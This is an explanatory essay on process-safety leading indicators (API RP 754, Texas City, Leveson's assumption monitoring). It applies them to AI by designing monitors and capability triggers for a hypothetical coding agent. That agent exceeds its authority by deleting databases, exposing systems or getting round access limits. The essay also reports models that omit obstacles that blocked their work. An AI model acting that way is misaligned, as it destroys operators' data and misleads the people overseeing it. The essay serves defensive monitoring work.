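HSE describes a traffic-light system for companies with several sites, in which a site can show red if any of its plants does. Unlike BP's averages, this rule doesn't hide one bad plant among several good ones.

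### Four tiers of events

The American standard is RP 754, which the American Petroleum Institute (API) published in 2010. API (2012) described the standard's four tiers at a public hearing in Houston. The last column of the table gives the likely equivalents at Texas City.

| Tier | What it counts | Likely example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | The 2004 furnace fire that caused $30 million in damage |
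| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Some of the smaller leaks among the 607 recorded in 2004 |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems that stop short of Tier 1 or 2 | Start-ups in which the tower's level rose too high |
| 4 | How well staff follow procedures and manage safety | The closure rate for process safety action items |

The tiers form a pyramid like Heinrich's triangle, but every level concerns process hazards. The pyramid therefore relies on a narrower idea, which Bellamy's data supported, that mild incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones of the same kind. AIChE (2016), the American chemical engineers' professional body, told its members that more frequent minor events might mean a major one is imminent, and promised that a well-designed set of indicators would serve as "your crystal ball".

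API defines Tier 1 and 2 events precisely and calculates their rate per 200,000 hours worked. The rate includes contractors, an important improvement because all 15 people killed at Texas City were contractors. Each company chooses its own indicators for Tiers 3 and 4, since a safe operating limit at one plant may be irrelevant at another.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which had asked for the standard, was only partly satisfied, and its main criticism was statistical. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, reported an estimate that a refinery with 2,000 workers, which is larger than most, would have one or two Tier 1 events a year. At that frequency, many sites could reliably detect an increase only if the rate at least doubled.

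API's later figures show the difficulty. In 2025, US refineries had 0.0574 Tier 1 events per 200,000 hours worked. At that rate, a site with 2,000 workers would average about 1.1 events a year and have a 32% chance of none in a given year. If its true rate doubled, it would still have a 10% chance of a year without any.

CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* lists other weaknesses. Companies can't compare their Tier 3 and 4 results, because each defines its own indicators. The standard also leaves out some releases that could be early signs of serious trouble, and it gives weak protection to employees who report near misses. The United Steelworkers union left the drafting committee in 2009 to protest the number of management members.

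CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) reports that the agency accepted the third edition of the standard and closed its recommendation, although the committee still lacked the range of outside members the agency had wanted. The agency did so because API had identified indicators and explained how to use them. The summary cites no evidence that the indicators predict major accidents.

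### Evidence that the indicators work

API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2010), the first edition of the standard, expected better safety but said that "the actual results can only be determined through its use". API has since published 15 years of data, shown in the table as five-year average rates per 200,000 hours.

| Period | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 rate |
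|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 0.0882 | 0.2215 |
| 2016–2020 | 0.0606 | 0.1624 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.0655 | 0.1605 |

Both rates fell by more than a quarter between the first and last periods. The fall in Tier 1, from 636 events to 440, is too large to be chance. However, all of it happened between the first two periods, and the largest one-year drop was from 147 events in 2015 to 84 in 2016. Such a sudden drop could reflect a change in reporting as well as safer refineries.

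The figures also depend on which companies take part. In 2011, API counted 165 Tier 1 events at 75 refineries, while AFPM, another trade association, counted 225 at 105 refineries and reported a rate about a quarter higher. Even a real fall in leaks would not show that using the indicators caused it, or that the worst accidents had become less likely.

Researchers who looked for such evidence found little. JPT's *Major Accident Indicators in High-Risk Industries* summarises a review of 174 documents, commissioned by Norway's petroleum safety regulator. The reviewers found a lack of documented relationships between indicators and major accident risk, and of proof that using indicators has any effect. Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019), in *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, reached a similar conclusion and pointed out that nobody had demonstrated the expected link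 between leading and lagging indicators.

These reviews found too little evidence to show whether the indicators work. Major accidents are so rare that a convincing test would need records from a very large number of plants. Clay, Kidd and colleagues (2019), in *Avoiding Engineering Catastrophe*, found that even a national regulator, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, has too few. Its database held about 350,000 cases, but only 464 were usable records of dangerous leaks and similar events with a coded cause. Ageing equipment was the main recorded cause of 45. The researchers had expected joints and moving parts to fail more often, but a surprising number of the releases in these cases came from the body of a pipe. Experts can therefore be wrong about which precursor to watch, even in an old industry.

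The main reason to trust indicators tied to a pathway is that they are connected to the physical causes of an accident. That is a better reason than BP had for trusting injury rates, but companies should still check whether the indicators predict accidents. Schmitz, Swuste and colleagues address this problem in *Predicting major accidents in the process industry based on the barrier status*, which examines the state of the safeguards in each accident scenario at an ammonia plant.

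### Watching the assumptions

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the search for general indicators may be a mistake. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2014), she noted that earlier efforts had concentrated on measures that apply across an industry, such as maintenance backlog. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Leading Indicators in the Petrochemical Industry* suggests that effective industry-wide indicators may not exist.

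Leveson's alternative starts from the assumptions that a system's safety depends on. Engineers design a plant using assumptions about how people will build and run it and what will surround it. An accident can happen because one of these assumptions was wrong from the beginning or stopped being true. In this approach, a leading indicator is a sign that an assumption no longer holds.

Flight Safety Foundation (2018) presented the method to aviation managers in four steps:

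1. Identify where the system is vulnerable.
2. List the existing controls and the assumptions behind them.
3. Develop an indicator for each assumption.
4. Plan what to do if the indicator gives a warning.

At Texas City, for example, a safety argument might have assumed that nobody would be working in trailers near the vent stack during a start-up. A manager could have checked this by walking round the site, without counting anything or calculating a rate, because one occupied trailer would have disproved it.

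This makes the method useful for rare accidents. Its main weakness is that people monitor only the assumptions they have written down, and the most dangerous ones may seem too obvious to write down. Leveson claims only that the method may succeed where others have had limited success.

### A coding agent that exceeds its authority

Both methods can be applied to AI. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write and install software. The company is worried that the agent will exceed its authority and destroy data or expose a private system to the internet. This could happen in four steps:

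1. The agent has access to live data or systems that its task doesn't require.
2. It does something harmful that nobody authorised, such as deleting a database.
3. Nobody notices in time to limit the damage.
4. The company can't restore the data, or can't close the exposed system before an outsider gets in.

The table gives one safeguard for each step and a signal of each of Hopkins's types: safety work done (A), failures in tests (B) and failures in use (C). The limits are illustrative.

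| Safeguard | Type A | Type B | Type C | Who collects them | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Share of agent accounts reviewed on schedule | Share of reviewed accounts with more access than they need | Tasks in which an agent used excess access | IT security team | Any agent account that can delete live data without approval |
| Approval by a person before risky actions | Share of planned approval tests done | Share of planted dangerous requests that staff approve | Confirmed unauthorised actions per 100,000 tasks | Internal auditors | One approved test request to delete live data, or a clear rise in unauthorised actions |
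| Alerts | Share of alert tests done on schedule | Share of simulated unauthorised actions that raise no alert within ten minutes | Real unauthorised actions that people discovered in some other way | IT security team | More than 5% missed in tests, or any missed in use |
| Recovery | Share of recovery drills done on schedule | Share of drills that lose data or leave a system exposed for over an hour | Real incidents with either result | Infrastructure team | Any such result involving critical data |

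Senior managers would also hear about any type A signal that fell below 90%. Because teams may try to improve their own numbers, someone from outside each team should check a sample of its results.

The company can also use Leveson's method by writing down the assumptions behind each safeguard. Recovery depends on the agent being unable to alter the backups, so the company should act at once if even one agent account has permission to change them. All the test results depend on the agent still using the same model and tools. If the company replaces the model, it needs to repeat the type B tests before relying on their results again.

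### How much a monthly count can show

Suppose the agent completes 200,000 tasks in a month and the auditors confirm 12 unauthorised actions, a rate of 6 per 100,000 tasks. If the actions occur independently, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 3.1 to 10.5 per 100,000.

The next month, with the same number of tasks, the auditors confirm 18. The rate has risen by half, to 9 per 100,000, but the new interval of about 5.3 to 14.2 overlaps most of the old one. If the true rate hadn't changed, two months would still differ by at least this much about 36% of the time. After 12 in the first month, the auditors would have to confirm about 25 in the second for the increase to be statistically significant by the usual test.

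The company should use the count only to judge whether the rate has changed, and should still investigate each of the 30 actions. HSE recommends an investigation each time a safeguard fails to achieve its outcome, and investigating a single deleted database may reveal a fault that could cause far worse damage.

A more frequent precursor would help with that judgement. Suppose the access limits blocked an attempted unauthorised action in 600 tasks in the first month and 900 in the second. This is also a rise of half, but the intervals are now about 276 to 325 and 421 to 480 per 100,000, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. At these numbers, the company could detect a rise as small as 12%, from 600 to about 670. It should count tasks instead of individual attempts, because one confused agent might try the same command hundreds of times.

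The extra precision depends on blocked and successful attempts rising together. Stricter limits may increase blocked attempts while reducing successful ones, so the company needs to track both counts and record when the limits change.

Better detection can also look like worsening behaviour. If 20 unauthorised actions occurred each month, auditors who found 60% of them would count 12, and auditors who found 90% would count 18. The company can check for this by measuring the share of simulated actions that people or alerts detect. If that share rose from 60% to 90% between the two months, better detection could explain the whole increase.

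### When one signal improves and another gets worse

OpenAI's results for two models it released in November 2026 show why a company should keep its signals separate. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

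Both signals matter in the coding-agent example. An agent that takes fewer improper actions would be less likely to delete something it shouldn't. But if it fails to mention that it couldn't find the backup file, an employee might believe a backup exists and approve a risky change.

A combined score could hide this. Suppose, with invented figures, that improper actions fall from 10% of tests to 4%, while failures to mention obstacles rise from 5% to 9%. The average failure rate falls from 7.5% to 6.5%, so the new model looks safer overall even though one failure has become nearly twice as common. Different weights could reverse that result, and the right weights depend on how the company uses the agent. A company that checks every file itself can tolerate more omissions than one that relies on the agent's reports.

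OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company that uses the same model in other software may not get this benefit, so it should measure omissions in its own set-up.

Overall industrial accident rates can hide differences between types of accident in the same way. In JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips*, an industry association's safety director celebrated a fall of more than 90% since 1985 in the fatal accident rate in oil and gas production. Explosions, fires and burns still caused 41% of the 32 deaths in 2024. The overall rate can't show whether the risk of an explosion has fallen as quickly as the risk of a vehicle accident.

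### Where capability tests belong

None of the signals in the coding-agent table is a capability score. Deleting a database may take only one command, so almost any model that can work as a coding agent can do it. A low score on a difficult hacking test would therefore give no reassurance about this pathway.

Capability tests are more useful for the parts of a pathway that require skill. An agent might have to find a hidden password or exploit a software flaw to get around its access limits. If a new model can do this in a test, the company should strengthen those limits before using the model, even if the old model has a perfect record. The main advantage of using a capability score as a trigger is that the company doesn't have to wait for an incident.

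The same approach works at a larger scale. The Five Eyes warning about cyberattacks in June 2026 and OpenAI's extra safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were early responses to high capability. Acting on high capability will cause some false alarms, because a capable model may never misbehave, but a false alarm often leads only to some delay and extra security work.

To give the company time to respond, the trigger should be well below the level that would defeat the safeguards. For instance, the company could tighten its access limits once a model gets round them in one test out of 100, instead of waiting until it succeeds half the time. The margin should also allow for weak elicitation, where testing fails to bring out the model's full ability.

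A low score can be reassuring only if the test is demanding and close to the feared task. For the coding agent, a good test would use a copy of the company's own systems, with realistic permissions and harmless data, and give the model many attempts and a large token budget. If the model still couldn't get round the limits in the copy, or even complete easier versions of the task, the company would have good evidence that it can't yet get round the real ones. Even a very low score on general programming puzzles would be much weaker evidence.

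### Costs and limits

The coding-agent table lists 12 signals for one pathway, so a company with ten such pathways would have to collect 120. HSE warns that busy managers quickly lose interest in a long list of indicators.

Tracking more signals also produces more false alarms. If each of 12 independent signals has a 5% chance of showing red in a month when nothing is wrong, at least one will show red in 46% of those months. With 120 signals, managers would see about six false alarms a month and might start to ignore them. Making each signal harder to trigger would reduce false alarms but also make the company slower to notice real trouble.

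HSE's solution is to monitor a few critical safeguards and review more widely when one shows a problem. In the coding-agent example, managers might see one result for each safeguard every month, while the teams that run the safeguards monitor the other results. This saves time but depends on choosing the right safeguards.

A company also can't choose signals for a pathway it hasn't thought of. It can look for gaps by recording every unexpected event, including those that fit none of the pathways on its list. If six of 30 events in a quarter don't fit, the list is clearly incomplete. It may be incomplete even if all 30 fit, because people tend to report what they have been told to look for.

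HSE recommends reviewing the set of indicators every few years, and changing it when a plant introduces a dangerous new process or loses experienced staff. A review every few years is too infrequent for AI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after Opus 5.5, so a company that always uses the newest model may need a review several times a year.

Some catastrophes may have no precursor that anyone can count. A small group using an AI model to make a biological weapon might ask questions that look like ordinary research and leave no failed attack for investigators to find. The developer can count requests that get past its misuse filter, but most may be unrelated to a serious plot, and the few that are related could be impossible to pick out.

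For such a pathway, the developer has to rely more on monitoring its assumptions and on triggers from capability tests. If it assumes that suppliers check who orders certain biological materials, for example, finding one that doesn't would be a reason to strengthen other safeguards. Any unusual warning also needs to be investigated, as the cold-temperature incident at Longford did. The developer would still have no failure rate to show whether its safeguards were good enough, so it would need a wide safety margin.
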